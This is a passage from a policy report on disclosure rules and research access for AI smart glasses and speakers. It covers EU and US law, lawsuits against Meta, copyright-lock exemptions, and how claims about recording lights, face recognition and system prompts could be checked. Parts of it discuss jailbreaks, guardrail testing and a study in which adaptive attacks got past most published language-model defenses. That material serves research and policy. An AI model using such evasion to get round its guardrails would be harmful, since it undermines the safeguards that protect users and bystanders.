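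Two other duties will help buyers more. A manufacturer must tell them the month and year security support ends, and once it releases a security update, it must publish information about the vulnerabilities it has fixed. It will no longer be enough to describe a security fix as "general enhancements", though a manufacturer could still use that phrase for an update that changes when the assistant takes a picture.

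### What owners can ask for

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, requires sellers of connected products to tell buyers before the sale what types of data the product can generate and roughly how much, whether it stores the data on the device or on a server, how long the company intends to keep the data, and how to retrieve or erase it. For products that reach the market after September 12, 2026, manufacturers must also let owners access the data directly where this is relevant and technically feasible.

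Meta probably published its notice about the data its glasses generate in response to this law, but the company decides case by case how long it keeps the data, so a buyer learns very little about retention from the notice.

Owners can also ask a company to send their data to someone else, so researchers could gather records from hundreds of volunteers. However, the act's preamble excludes content such as photos and recordings, and conclusions the company has drawn from the data. A company can also refuse to hand over trade secrets if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.

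The GDPR gives people broader rights over their personal data. They can ask a company for a copy of the data, and ask why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it will be kept. The company normally has a month to answer. The Hamburg team used this right to obtain its exports from Meta. Companies must also assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. Regulators can demand these assessments, but the law does not require companies to publish them.

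Someone filmed by a stranger's glasses has the same right to a copy, but may find that right almost impossible to exercise. Meta would have to work out which pictures show that person, most obviously by using face recognition, and the GDPR does not oblige a company to identify people just to answer such requests.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse people's requests for their own data when people abuse such requests for purposes other than protecting that data. The proposal is part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus and is not yet law. Depending on the final wording, a company might use it to refuse researchers who request their own data to study a device.

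### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to the assistant itself, because it regulates models and the systems built on them. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated pictures, sound and text in a way that software can detect. A deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. Neither duty requires a company to explain how the assistant reached its answer or what instructions it had.

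Since August 2025, companies that develop general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, have also had to publish a summary of the content they used for training and keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. They must give some of this documentation to companies that build products on their models. A device maker that uses another company's model may therefore learn more about the model than the device's owner can.

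The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to learn much of what black-box testers cannot, but it must protect trade secrets. Because the powers concern the model, it would not learn from them when a pair of glasses turns on its recording light.

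A voluntary code of practice accompanies the rules. Companies that follow its safety chapter report to the AI Office on how their most capable models should behave. The report includes the system prompt and the topics the models should refuse. The code is one of the few official European documents that provide for disclosure of a system prompt. However, the report is confidential, and a prompt supplied with a model may differ from the one used on a speaker. Meta declined to sign the code.

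The digital omnibus has also delayed a disclosure requirement that could apply to smart glasses. Companies that offer remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance without their involvement, will have to register the system in a largely public EU database. The requirement would probably cover a feature like NameTag. It was due to start in August 2026, but the May deal delayed it to December 2, 2027.

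### Disclosure in the United States

Federal agencies can now learn more about an assistant than the public can. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order lists the system prompt among the things a vendor could disclose to show compliance. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report problems. It gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

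The agency receives these documents as a customer. The order also directed the budget office to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. If someone requested an agency's copy under freedom of information law, the agency would probably cite the exemption for confidential business information. The guidance covers consumer devices only if an agency buys them.

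The U.S. Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label meant to help ordinary buyers of connected products. The label includes a code that links to a public page about each product. The page would show how long the manufacturer will supply security updates and whether it keeps a software bill of materials, but not the contents of that list. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the program, withdrew in December 2025, and none of the large companies' AI devices appears to carry the label.

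California requires more disclosure than the federal government. Since January 1, 2026, large developers of the most advanced models have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new model. Developers of generative AI must also publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. These documents could help a researcher, but they don't have to describe a particular device.

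Another California law requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. It exempts stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant if the assistant does not sustain a relationship with the user or produce responses likely to provoke emotions. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's planned speaker will learn about its owner and move to seem alive. If so, it might not qualify for the exemption.

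From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and other recording devices sold in California must offer to embed a hidden mark in each picture or recording that identifies the device and the time. If this covers smart glasses, as seems likely, someone who finds a secret video of themselves online could check whether glasses recorded it, but only if the mark survived editing and uploading.

Federal regulators can also act against companies that break their own published promises, as they did over Alexa recordings. This makes privacy notices more trustworthy but also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

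### How little reaches the public

| Rule | What companies must disclose | Who receives it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reports | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Authorities; affected users get a notice | September 11, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: technical file | Software bill of materials, security documentation | Regulators on request | December 11, 2027 |
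| EU Cyber Resilience Act: user information | End of security support; vulnerabilities fixed | Buyers and the public | December 11, 2027 |
| EU Data Act | Types of data, storage, intended retention | Buyers, before purchase | September 12, 2025 |
| GDPR | Purposes, recipients, retention, copy of the data | The person concerned; regulators can demand more | May 25, 2018 |
| EU AI Act: transparency | That the user is dealing with AI; marks on generated content | Users and people who receive the content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marks on existing systems |
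| EU AI Act: training data | Summary of the content used for training | Public | August 2, 2025; older models by August 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act: model documentation | How the company built and tested the model | AI Office on request; partly companies that use the model | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| US federal purchasing guidance | Model documentation, possibly the system prompt | Federal agencies | March 2026 |
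| US Cyber Trust Mark (voluntary) | Length of support, basic security facts | Public | No labeled AI device found |
| California: advanced models | Risk plans and model reports | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| California: training data | Summary of datasets | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| California: recording devices | Hidden mark showing a picture's origin | Anyone who has the file | January 1, 2028 |

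None of these rules requires a company to publish a device's firmware, system prompt or filter rules. Companies give the most revealing documents to regulators, who may not have the staff to study them. The public disclosures mostly cover security support and training data, and an owner cannot use them to find out why an assistant declined a question.

### The regulators' statement on bystanders

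On October 13, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses*, which explains who is responsible when glasses process other people's data. A wearer who sends a video only to a relative is usually exempt from the GDPR, but the company behind the glasses is not. The board specifically mentions an AI provider that analyzes a picture with other people in it to describe the wearer's surroundings.

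That example almost exactly describes a wearer asking the glasses "What am I looking at?" According to the EDPB, the company must itself inform the people in the picture and should not rely on the wearer to do so. This is a problem for Meta because the Hamburg team found that the light on Meta's second-generation glasses stays off when wearers ask such questions.

If national regulators enforced this view, Meta would have to find a way to tell bystanders that it is processing their pictures, and why. It would also have to justify any use of those pictures for training. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports that the board considers bystanders' consent difficult to obtain. The main alternative is to claim a "legitimate interest" in training, which the board considers particularly difficult to demonstrate. However, the board's statement is not binding,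 names no manufacturer, and would not require Meta to publish any code.

A survey by HateAid, a German organization that campaigns against digital violence, suggests that a brighter light would not be enough. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that 61% of the adults surveyed did not correctly recognize the light as a recording signal. HateAid is not neutral, since it wants a ban on one of the models. Its question differs from the one the Hamburg team studied, because people can see the light and still not know what it means.

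EU governments have backed changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier. In October 2026 they supported explicitly recognizing legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and dropped the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object, according to Soares. People would have to use the existing right to object, which a company can sometimes override. The changes still need the European Parliament's agreement.

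Either version of the right to object helps only people who know someone filmed them. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training."

### The senators' questions

In the United States, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, wrote to Meta in late October 2026 to press it for answers about its glasses. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) lists several of their questions. They asked what safeguards Meta has against capturing intimate pictures without consent, whether it assessed the glasses' potential for voyeurism, which pictures it uses to train AI, and whether people can have data about them deleted. Yildirim reports that they also asked whether Meta had tested the glasses for safety before releasing them.

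A full answer from Meta to the senators would reveal more than any of the disclosure rules require. The senators wrote that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021, so an internal assessment probably exists. Publishing it would show which dangers the company expected and which safeguards it considered and rejected. Outsiders would still be unable to verify Meta's account of the training data.

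Meta had until November 25 to reply to a letter from two senators, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). No reply appears to have become public by early December. The senators cannot compel a reply by letter, since that would take a committee subpoena.

In March, Markey, Wyden and fellow senator Jeff Merkley had already asked Meta how it would obtain consent and handle biometric data if it added face recognition to its glasses, with a deadline of April 6, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. By then the companion app had contained parts of NameTag for about two months, but the public did not learn this until June.

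### The Dutch and German cases

The consumer organization Consumentenbond, the online safety foundation Offlimits and the journalism platform The Firewall are suing Meta and EssilorLuxottica in Amsterdam over their smart glasses. Consumentenbond (2026) says it went to court because Meta refused to change the glasses. At a hearing on November 26, the groups asked the court to halt sales, order changes to glasses people already own, and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by December 24.

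Meta's lawyers argued that a provider cannot be held responsible for misuse of its glasses, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026). The argument is serious when a wearer films strangers in secret, since phone makers are not usually held responsible for how people use a phone's camera. It is much weaker as a defense of what Meta does with the pictures on its own servers, because wearers do not control that.

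According to The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, the claimants complain that Meta does not say exactly which data it takes or how it trains AI with them. The case may not reveal much about this, because these are summary proceedings, which are designed for quick decisions and leave little room for examining evidence. Outsiders could easily check a sales ban in any shop, but a ban on training would be very hard to verify without access to Meta's records.

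The German suit is more directly about disclosure. Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) reports that the Federation of German Consumer Organizations announced legal action over the glasses on November 24. According to Soares, the federation sued Ray-Ban on the grounds that buyers were not told that wearing the glasses in public can breach privacy law, and it began separate proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. If the federation wins, shops and websites may have to warn customers before they pay. That would help buyers but reveal nothing new about the software.

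Two other cases could give prosecutors or plaintiffs access to Meta's internal documents. In August, HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Germany over the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer (trend.at, *Strafanzeige gegen Meta in Deutschland wegen KI-Brillen*, 2026). If prosecutors open a full investigation, they could search offices and seize records. In the United States, more than 70 people are suing Meta over intimate pictures that its contractors saw, according to Cole. American courts can order a company to give its opponents internal emails and test results before trial. But judges often keep such material confidential, and many cases settle before the public sees it.

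### Breaking a digital lock in the United States

Researchers can examine a device themselves instead of waiting for a court, but in the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may restrict how they do it. This 1998 law prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, and encryption can be such a measure, so someone who decrypts the firmware in their own smart glasses may break the law even if they never share it.

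Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One of them, first granted in 2015, covers security research. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner. The researcher must also search for security flaws in good faith, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

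The protection that the exemption gives someone studying an AI device depends on what they are looking for. A bug that lets a stranger switch on the microphone is plainly a security flaw. An undisclosed recording mode that the manufacturer built on purpose is less clearly one, although a researcher could argue that it makes owners less safe. An instruction to recommend a partner's shops is probably not a security flaw. The exemption is therefore more useful for finding out what a device records and sends than for finding out what instructions it follows.

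The exemption also doesn't permit researchers to distribute tools for breaking digital locks, because the Librarian of Congress has no power to lift that part of the ban. A laboratory could publish its findings about a smart speaker but be unable to share the program it used with another laboratory, which makes the results harder to check.

The law contains a permanent exception for protecting personal information, which is relevant to glasses and speakers but very narrow. It covers software that collects information about a person's online activities without conspicuous notice, and it only allows people to identify and disable that collection. A company can avoid the exception by clearly disclosing the collection and offering a way to prevent it.

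### The refused exemption for AI research

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a separate exemption for generative AI research that would let people bypass technical measures to study bias and other harmful behavior that does not count as a security flaw. Groups representing film studios, record companies and other rights holders objected that the proposal was too vague and that its supporters had not shown that section 1201 was causing the problem.

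The Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The main reason was that researchers' difficulties came mostly from sources other than the law against breaking digital locks, such as companies suspending their accounts or limiting their queries. A chatbot's model runs on the company's servers, and a researcher who sends it unusual questions may not be breaking any lock that the law protects, while an exemption would not have stopped the company from closing the researcher's account.

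This reasoning is sound for chatbots but less convincing for AI devices. When a speaker stores a model, a filter or a set of instructions in encrypted form, section 1201 is an obstacle to researchers who want to examine it. Apple's instruction files became public because people could read them on their computers. If Apple had encrypted them, an American who wanted to study their wording for bias would have had a much stronger argument for an exemption than the petitioners had in 2024.

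The current exemptions expire in October 2027. If the Copyright Office is following its previous timetable, petitions for new ones were due in the summer of 2026, and it will collect arguments over the winter and spring. Researchers are unlikely to get relief from the courts in the meantime. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected security researcher Matthew Green's claim that section 1201 violates freedom of speech.

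### What European researchers may do

Under the EU's Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract cannot take this right away. A researcher who measures an Amazon Echo's traffic or asks it many questions can rely on this right for the software in the speaker. The right does not extend to the software on Amazon's servers, which the researcher has no copy of.

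Decompiling, which means turning a program back into something closer to source code, is more restricted. The directive allows it when someone needs information to make another program work with the original. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. Neither rule clearly covers someone who wants to know whether a pair of glasses can record with the light off, because that person isn't building a compatible product and may not be trying to fix an error.

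European trade secret law treats taking apart and testing a publicly sold product as a lawful way to learn its secrets, unless a valid contract forbids it. Researchers are therefore fairly well protected against claims that they stole secrets, but less well protected against claims that they infringed copyright while decompiling. National computer crime laws add uncertainty.

Data protection authorities are in a much stronger position than researchers. They can order a company to provide information and can inspect its equipment, and companies that obstruct them risk large fines. The Hamburg team instead worked largely as any skilled owner could, without the information Meta's engineers could have provided.

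### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Companies can use their terms of service to discourage research without going to court. For AI products, these terms commonly forbid reverse engineering, automated queries and attempts to get around safety measures. A guardrail test can easily break one of them, since the tester has to ask for things the assistant should refuse.

Breaking a website's terms is usually not a crime in the United States. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main computer crime law narrowly, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue for breach of contract, and the department's policy is no defense.

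The company can also close the researcher's account, which has more serious consequences for a device than for a website. Someone banned from a chatbot can often open a new account or use another company's product, but someone banned from the account behind their smart glasses may be left with expensive glasses whose smart features no longer work, and may lose photos and settings too. The volunteers that researchers would need for realistic tests therefore have a good reason to refuse.

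### What bug bounties cover

Many large companies run programs called bug bounties, in which they invite outsiders to report flaws and pay them for serious ones. The companies usually promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. These programs have produced valuable findings, including a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

Companies set the scope of their bounty programs according to what they want to know. Most programs cover security, so a way to steal a stranger's recordings would qualify, but evidence that an assistant gives children dangerous advice might not. When Google started a separate bounty program for its AI products in 2025, it excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its guardrails, and most complaints about the content of answers. Google asked people to report those through the products themselves. It had a reasonable argument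 for this, since its developers need many examples to correct a model's behavior and paying for a single report rarely leads to a fix. Even so, the exclusion leaves people who test guardrails with less protection than those who test security.

Companies also decide when a finding may become public. A short delay protects device owners while the company prepares a fix. If the delay has no limit, or the company decides the behavior is not a flaw, owners may never learn of the finding.

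### Proposals for a safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing AI systems in good faith if they follow reasonable rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

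Deciding who counts as a researcher is difficult. A company that receives a hundred requests for instructions on stalking someone cannot easily tell whether they come from a university team or a stalker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organizations, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. They do not want the company alone to judge whether a researcher is acting in good faith, because it has an interest in the outcome.

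*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, recommends standard reports for AI flaws and a center that would pass each report to every company it affects. This would suit devices that several companies build together. Someone who noticed Samsung's planned glasses giving a false answer about an emergency could report it without working out whether Samsung or Google was responsible. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research, which its customers can adopt.

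A company can withdraw or reinterpret a voluntary promise not to sue, and the promise binds nobody else. If a speaker contains software from several suppliers, a promise from the company selling it does not stop the others from suing. Only Congress or the Librarian of Congress could change how section 1201 applies.

### The case for keeping devices closed

Rights holders have a legitimate reason to defend digital locks, because phones and home displays that run AI assistants also play films and music, and a method for accessing their software might help people copy those works. The Copyright Office can reduce this risk by limiting an exemption to research and forbidding its use for infringement, as it does for security research. The risk is also much smaller for the firmware that operates a recording light than for the software on a device that streams films.

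Device makers argue that secrecy protects their customers. If a company published its filter's exact rules, people could test requests against them until they found one that would get through. A complete list of components would help attackers find devices with outdated ones. Companies also spend a great deal on their prompts and software, and a competitor could copy a published prompt in seconds. Disclosure to regulators, under a duty of confidentiality, avoids most of these problems.

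These arguments justify withholding some details, and they are strong for unfixed security flaws. They are much weaker for information that attackers don't need, such as how long a company keeps a picture, how often its privacy filter misses a face, or whether it has changed an assistant's instructions since last month. Confidential disclosure also depends on the regulator having the time and expertise to examine what companies submit. American regulators had authority over Volkswagen's cars for years, but it took a road test by outsiders to alert them.

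A safe harbor would have protected those outsiders from some legal risks, but it would not have given them Volkswagen's source code. Similarly, legal protection lets researchers examine the parts of an AI device they can reach, but they can see records on a company's servers only if the company gives them access, as some AI developers do with embedded evaluators.

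## What would companies have to disclose for their claims to be checked?

A maker of AI glasses could make many of its claims checkable without publishing all its code. How much it has to disclose depends on the claim. Researchers can test a claim about a recording light with a pair of glasses and a meter, but they need evidence from the company's servers to check a claim about the assistant's instructions.

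The table covers four claims such a company might make. Meta has said that the light on its glasses always comes on when they capture images, and shop staff tell customers that the glasses have no facial recognition technology. The claims about instructions and refusals are invented.

| Claim | What would have to be public | What auditors could see in confidence | Check that becomes possible | What stays unproved |
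|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on whenever the camera records | What counts as recording; every use of the camera, with its light pattern; brightness at set angles; a log of firmware versions | Circuit diagrams; source code for the camera and light | Measure the camera and light together in each listed use; search the code for other ways to start the camera | That people notice the light; that nobody has altered a particular pair |
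| No face recognition runs | Whether the claim covers glasses, app and servers; every model that processes pictures; remote switches and their positions | Server code; the history of each switch, including staff accounts | Compare the models in the app and firmware with the list; establish whether any account ever had the feature | That no other system processes stored pictures later; that wearers don't use another company's face search |
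| These are the assistant's standing instructions | Full text with dates, products, regions and models | Sensitive passages; rules for choosing between versions | Match the text with a hash from an attested server; compare answers before and after a dated change | That the model follows the instructions; that training or web results don't outweigh them |
| The assistant refuses a stated kind of request | The exact rule, with borderline examples; numbers of trials and failures; languages and versions tested | Unpublished test questions; filter settings; failures in real use | Repeat the public tests; have auditors run the unpublished ones | Failures too rare for the tests to find; requests unlike those tested; later versions |

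### The light is on whenever the camera records

The company first has to define "records". Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, separates storing pictures from processing them only to perform a function. By that definition, glasses that sent a photo to a server to identify a bridge and then discarded it might not count as recording. The distinction makes sense for a robot vacuum cleaner that uses a camera to avoid a chair, but it is less helpful to a stranger on the bridge, who can't tell whether the company will keep the picture.

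Bitkom also commissioned a representative survey of Germans aged 16 and over. In it, 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, 76% did not want other people to record them with such glasses, and 82% thought a clearly visible signal during recording was important. These figures don't show what people expect when a camera processes images without recording them.

A claim about the hardware would be less ambiguous. The company could state that the light is on whenever the camera's sensor captures an image, for any purpose. It would then list every function that uses the camera, such as photos, videos, live streams and questions to the assistant, and give the light's pattern and minimum duration for each.

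The list should include brightness, because a light can be on without anyone noticing it. For a small light, the illumination that reaches a bystander's eye is

*E* = *I* / *d*²,

where *I* is the light's intensity in that direction and *d* is the distance. Someone twice as far away receives a quarter as much. If Meta published the intensity at several angles, researchers could plan the volunteer tests that might narrow the disagreement between the Hamburg team and the Federal Network Agency.

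With the list, a laboratory could open a pair of glasses and measure the current to the sensor and the light while running each function. If the sensor captured an image while the light stayed dark, even once, the claim would be false. Finding no such case would be weaker evidence, because the laboratory can only test functions it knows how to start and could miss a mode that starts on a command from the server.

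Inspectors need to read the firmware to search for such a mode. They would trace every instruction that can start the camera and check what happens to the light. Some of that code probably belongs to suppliers such as Qualcomm, and Meta may have no right to publish it, but auditors could read it under a confidentiality agreement. Remote attestation could then be used to check whether the glasses people wear run the version the auditors read.

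### Wiring the light to the camera

A designer could avoid much of this work by powering the camera and the light through a single switch, so that the firmware can only turn on both or neither. White lights usually need a higher voltage than an image sensor, so the designer would put the switch before the parts that adjust the voltage and ensure that software can't turn off the light further along the circuit.

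That last condition is easy to get wrong. In *iSeeYou* (2014), Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University examined older Apple computers in which the same standby signal put the webcam's sensor to sleep and turned off its light. Software could make the sensor ignore the signal, so the camera could work with the light off. Apple has since said that it designed its laptops so that the camera can't turn on without the light.

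An engineer can verify this kind of wiring between the camera and light by opening a few pairs of glasses and tracing the circuit. The result also stays valid longer than the result of a software test, because no update can rewire glasses that people already own. The company would need to publish a circuit diagram for the camera and light, which reveals far less than the source code.

The wiring has drawbacks, though the parts are cheap. If the glasses keep the sensor powered to take photos quickly, the light stays on too, and people may learn to ignore it. A single photo can take a fraction of a second, so a timing circuit would have to keep the light on long enough for someone to see it. Battery life is a smaller problem, because a light that draws 10 milliamperes would use about 6% of the first Ray-Ban Meta's 160 mAh battery in an hour of video, and a negligible amount for a photo.

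Shared power protects people from the company's software and from hackers, but not from a wearer who covers or breaks the light. HateAid, which filed the criminal complaint against Meta in Germany, wants indicators that bystanders can notice and nobody can tamper with, according to Notebookcheck. Meeting both demands would require a brighter light, a reliable way to detect when it is covered, and better wiring.

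A physical shutter is simpler still. It blocks the lens whatever the firmware does, and anyone can see whether it is closed. Several of Amazon's Echo Show displays have one. On glasses, a brightly colored shutter could reassure people across a table, but the wearer would have to open it before asking about a menu or a street sign, which defeats part of the purpose of hands-free glasses. A shutter also leaves the microphones working, so they need their own switch, like the Echo's button.

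The inconvenience would be smaller for a speaker with a camera, such as the one OpenAI is reportedly planning, because it mostly stays in one place. A camera shutter and a microphone switch would let buyers check two important promises the day they unpacked it.

### No face recognition runs

As NameTag showed, the company has to state that this claim covers the app and the servers as well as the glasses. It also has to define recognition. The definition should include creating a digital fingerprint of a face that could match the same face later, even before anyone attaches a name to it, but not finding a face in order to blur it.

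Failing to find a feature doesn't prove that it is absent. A company can instead make a claim that outsiders could disprove, such as "These are all the models that process pictures, and none of them produces a faceprint." It would publish each model's purpose, size and hash, and say where the model runs.

A researcher who then unpacked the app and found a model missing from the list could show that the list was false without working out what the model does. If Meta had published such a list in early 2026, it would have had to include NameTag's three models or omit them and risk discovery. A regulator could also act more easily on a false list than on suspicious names in a database.

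Companies would also need to list the switches they can change remotely, because there can be too many combinations for outsiders to test. Software with *k* independent on-off switches has 2^*k* possible configurations. Twenty switches give 1,048,576, and a large app may have many more switches than that. The list could include each switch's default position, any differences between countries, and the date of each change.

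Companies would reasonably object that a public list of feature switches reveals unannounced products. For a new menu or photo effect, they could publish only a code name and tell auditors what the switch does. Switches that start a sensor or identify people should be described publicly, because bystanders bear the risk. An auditor with access to Meta's server records could also establish whether the company had ever enabled NameTag for anyone.

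These disclosures would still leave some doubt. A general model that describes pictures may be able to name famous people even if nobody built it to do so. If the company relies on the model to refuse, its claim about face recognition depends partly on how often the model fails to refuse. The company could also run stored pictures through a different system months later, and the list for the glasses would not reveal it.

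Disclosures about a company's own software would also miss what other companies' software does with the device's data. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, which combined video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses with a public face search engine to identify strangers. Meta's own software did not recognize the faces. A company might therefore honestly say "no face recognition runs" about a product that still helps someone identify a passenger on a train.

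### What to publish for each device

The same few kinds of information recur across the four claims:

- The firmware, app and model versions in use, shown to the owner. Test results mean little without them.
- A change log that describes changes in behavior, including changes on the server. "The assistant may now take a picture without an explicit request" is a useful entry.
- Dormant features and remote switches, with their positions by region and date.
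- System prompts, each with its start and end date and the products and models that use it.
- Guardrail policies and test results, including the number of trials and the failures.
- A software bill of materials for the device and the app.
- Firmware in a public log, with source code and reproducible builds where possible.

AI companies already provide some of this to programmers. For example, OpenAI gives dated names to many of the model versions it offers through its programming interface, so a programmer can keep using one version and repeat a test on it. Owners of AI glasses usually can't choose to stay on one model version for repeat tests.

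A company that wants to keep a prompt secret for a while could commit to it in advance. It would choose a long random value *r*, combine it with the prompt *p*, and publish

*c* = *H*(*r*, *p*),

where *H* is a hash function. The random value stops outsiders from guessing likely prompts and hashing them to see which one matches. When the company later releases *r* and *p*, anyone can confirm that the text has not changed since the date of the commitment. To show that the servers used this prompt and no other, the company would still need attestation.

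A company should report how many trials it ran and how many failed. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* after no failures in *n* independent trials (the rule of three), 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. A company that saw two failures in 2,000 trials could therefore advertise a refusal rate of 99.9%, although the true failure rate might be as high as 0.3%. It should also report how often the assistant refuses harmless requests, such as a blind owner asking whether somebody is standing at the door.

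Software bills of materials are most useful in an emergency. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component built into thousands of products, and many companies struggled to work out which of their products contained it. With a list of each product's components, they could have searched for the name. The list is much less informative about code that a company wrote itself, so it may not show why the assistant took a picture.

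Companies can already publish logs of the firmware on consumer devices. In 2023 Google introduced Pixel Binary Transparency, a public log of the operating system images for its Pixel phones. An owner with some technical skill can check whether the phone's software matches an entry in the log, which makes it hard to secretly give one person an altered version.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

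The best-known attempt to score AI companies' disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, worth one point each, about how a company builds its leading model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

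The researchers revised the questions between those editions, so the drop does not measure only changes in the companies' conduct. A company also earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. Even so, the scores give companies a reason to answer questions they would otherwise ignore, and show outsiders which questions companies still avoid.

The index scores companies on their leading models, so it doesn't cover devices. It has no questions about when a pair of glasses turns on its light or whether a speaker's microphone button cuts power to the microphone. A company could get full marks without telling the owners of its glasses anything more about the firmware. Researchers could easily apply the same method to devices by checking whether the maker of each one lists every use of the camera, dates its system prompts, and publishes the settings of its remote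 switches.

### What open projects have managed

Home Assistant, an open-source system for controlling a home, offers the closest example of a more open AI device. Nabu Casa, the company that supports it, began selling a small voice device for $59 in December 2024. The source code of the device's firmware is public, and owners can install their own version. A physical switch cuts power to the microphones.

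Owners can also choose whether the device sends their speech to a cloud service or to a computer at home. If they choose the home computer, a researcher can confirm with a network monitor that nothing leaves the house. If they connect a language model, they can read and edit its main instructions in the settings, such as "keep answers short", without having to ask the assistant what its rules are.

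The main drawbacks are extra effort and weaker performance. Home Assistant's documentation has listed a processing time of about eight seconds for a spoken command on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap small computer, compared with less than a second on a more powerful one. The owner also has to maintain that computer. A good language model needs even stronger hardware, and an owner who chooses a cloud model instead again relies on a company's closed servers and any instructions it adds there.

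A $59 speaker doesn't show that open glasses would be equally cheap, because it has no camera, plugs into the wall and has plenty of room inside. An owner who can replace the firmware on glasses can also switch off the recording light, a problem that a speaker largely avoids. Bystanders are better protected if anyone can read the firmware but the glasses accept only signed versions. A company could reasonably publish the code that controls the light and still refuse to let owners change it.

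Google and partners, including the British nonprofit lowRISC, launched OpenTitan in 2019 to develop a security chip with a publicly available design. Such a chip checks a device's first software before it runs and can protect the keys used for attestation. In February 2025, Google announced that Nuvoton had begun manufacturing the chips, with Chromebooks among the first uses.

A group of well-funded organizations therefore needed more than five years to go from announcement to production. Another company can now build on their work, which should make the next product cheaper. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it, and the chip can only establish which firmware a device is running.

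### Objections to disclosure

The case for trade secrets is particularly strong for glasses. The software that runs a camera, five microphones and an AI assistant on a tiny battery may be a large part of what makes one pair better than another. A competitor in a country where Meta could not easily sue might copy published source code within weeks.

A company could publish a table of its device's light patterns or a model's version number without giving rivals much to copy, and it could show the code itself only to auditors.

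Publishing firmware or lists of components could help attackers, and this risk is greater for glasses than for servers. Apple can quickly repair the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, but unused glasses may go months without an update. AI tools that search code for flaws add to the risk, though they also help researchers. An attacker willing to open a pair of glasses may obtain the firmware anyway, in which case secrecy mainly stops people who obey the law.

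Published prompts, like published filter rules, can help people evade guardrails. If a prompt listed phrases that suggest someone is stalking a former partner, a stalker who read it would know what not to say. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one. They got through most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

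That experiment gives reasons both to withhold the list of phrases and to publish it. Attackers do better when they adapt to a defense, which favors withholding the list. But the original tests had made the defenses look much stronger than they were, and a company that keeps its guardrail secret may overestimate it in the same way. A leak could also suddenly end the protection that secrecy provides. The company could publish the rest of the prompt, mark where it removed a passage, and show the passage to auditors. It would have no such reason to withhold an instruction to recommend a partner's shops, because publishing that makes nobody less safe.

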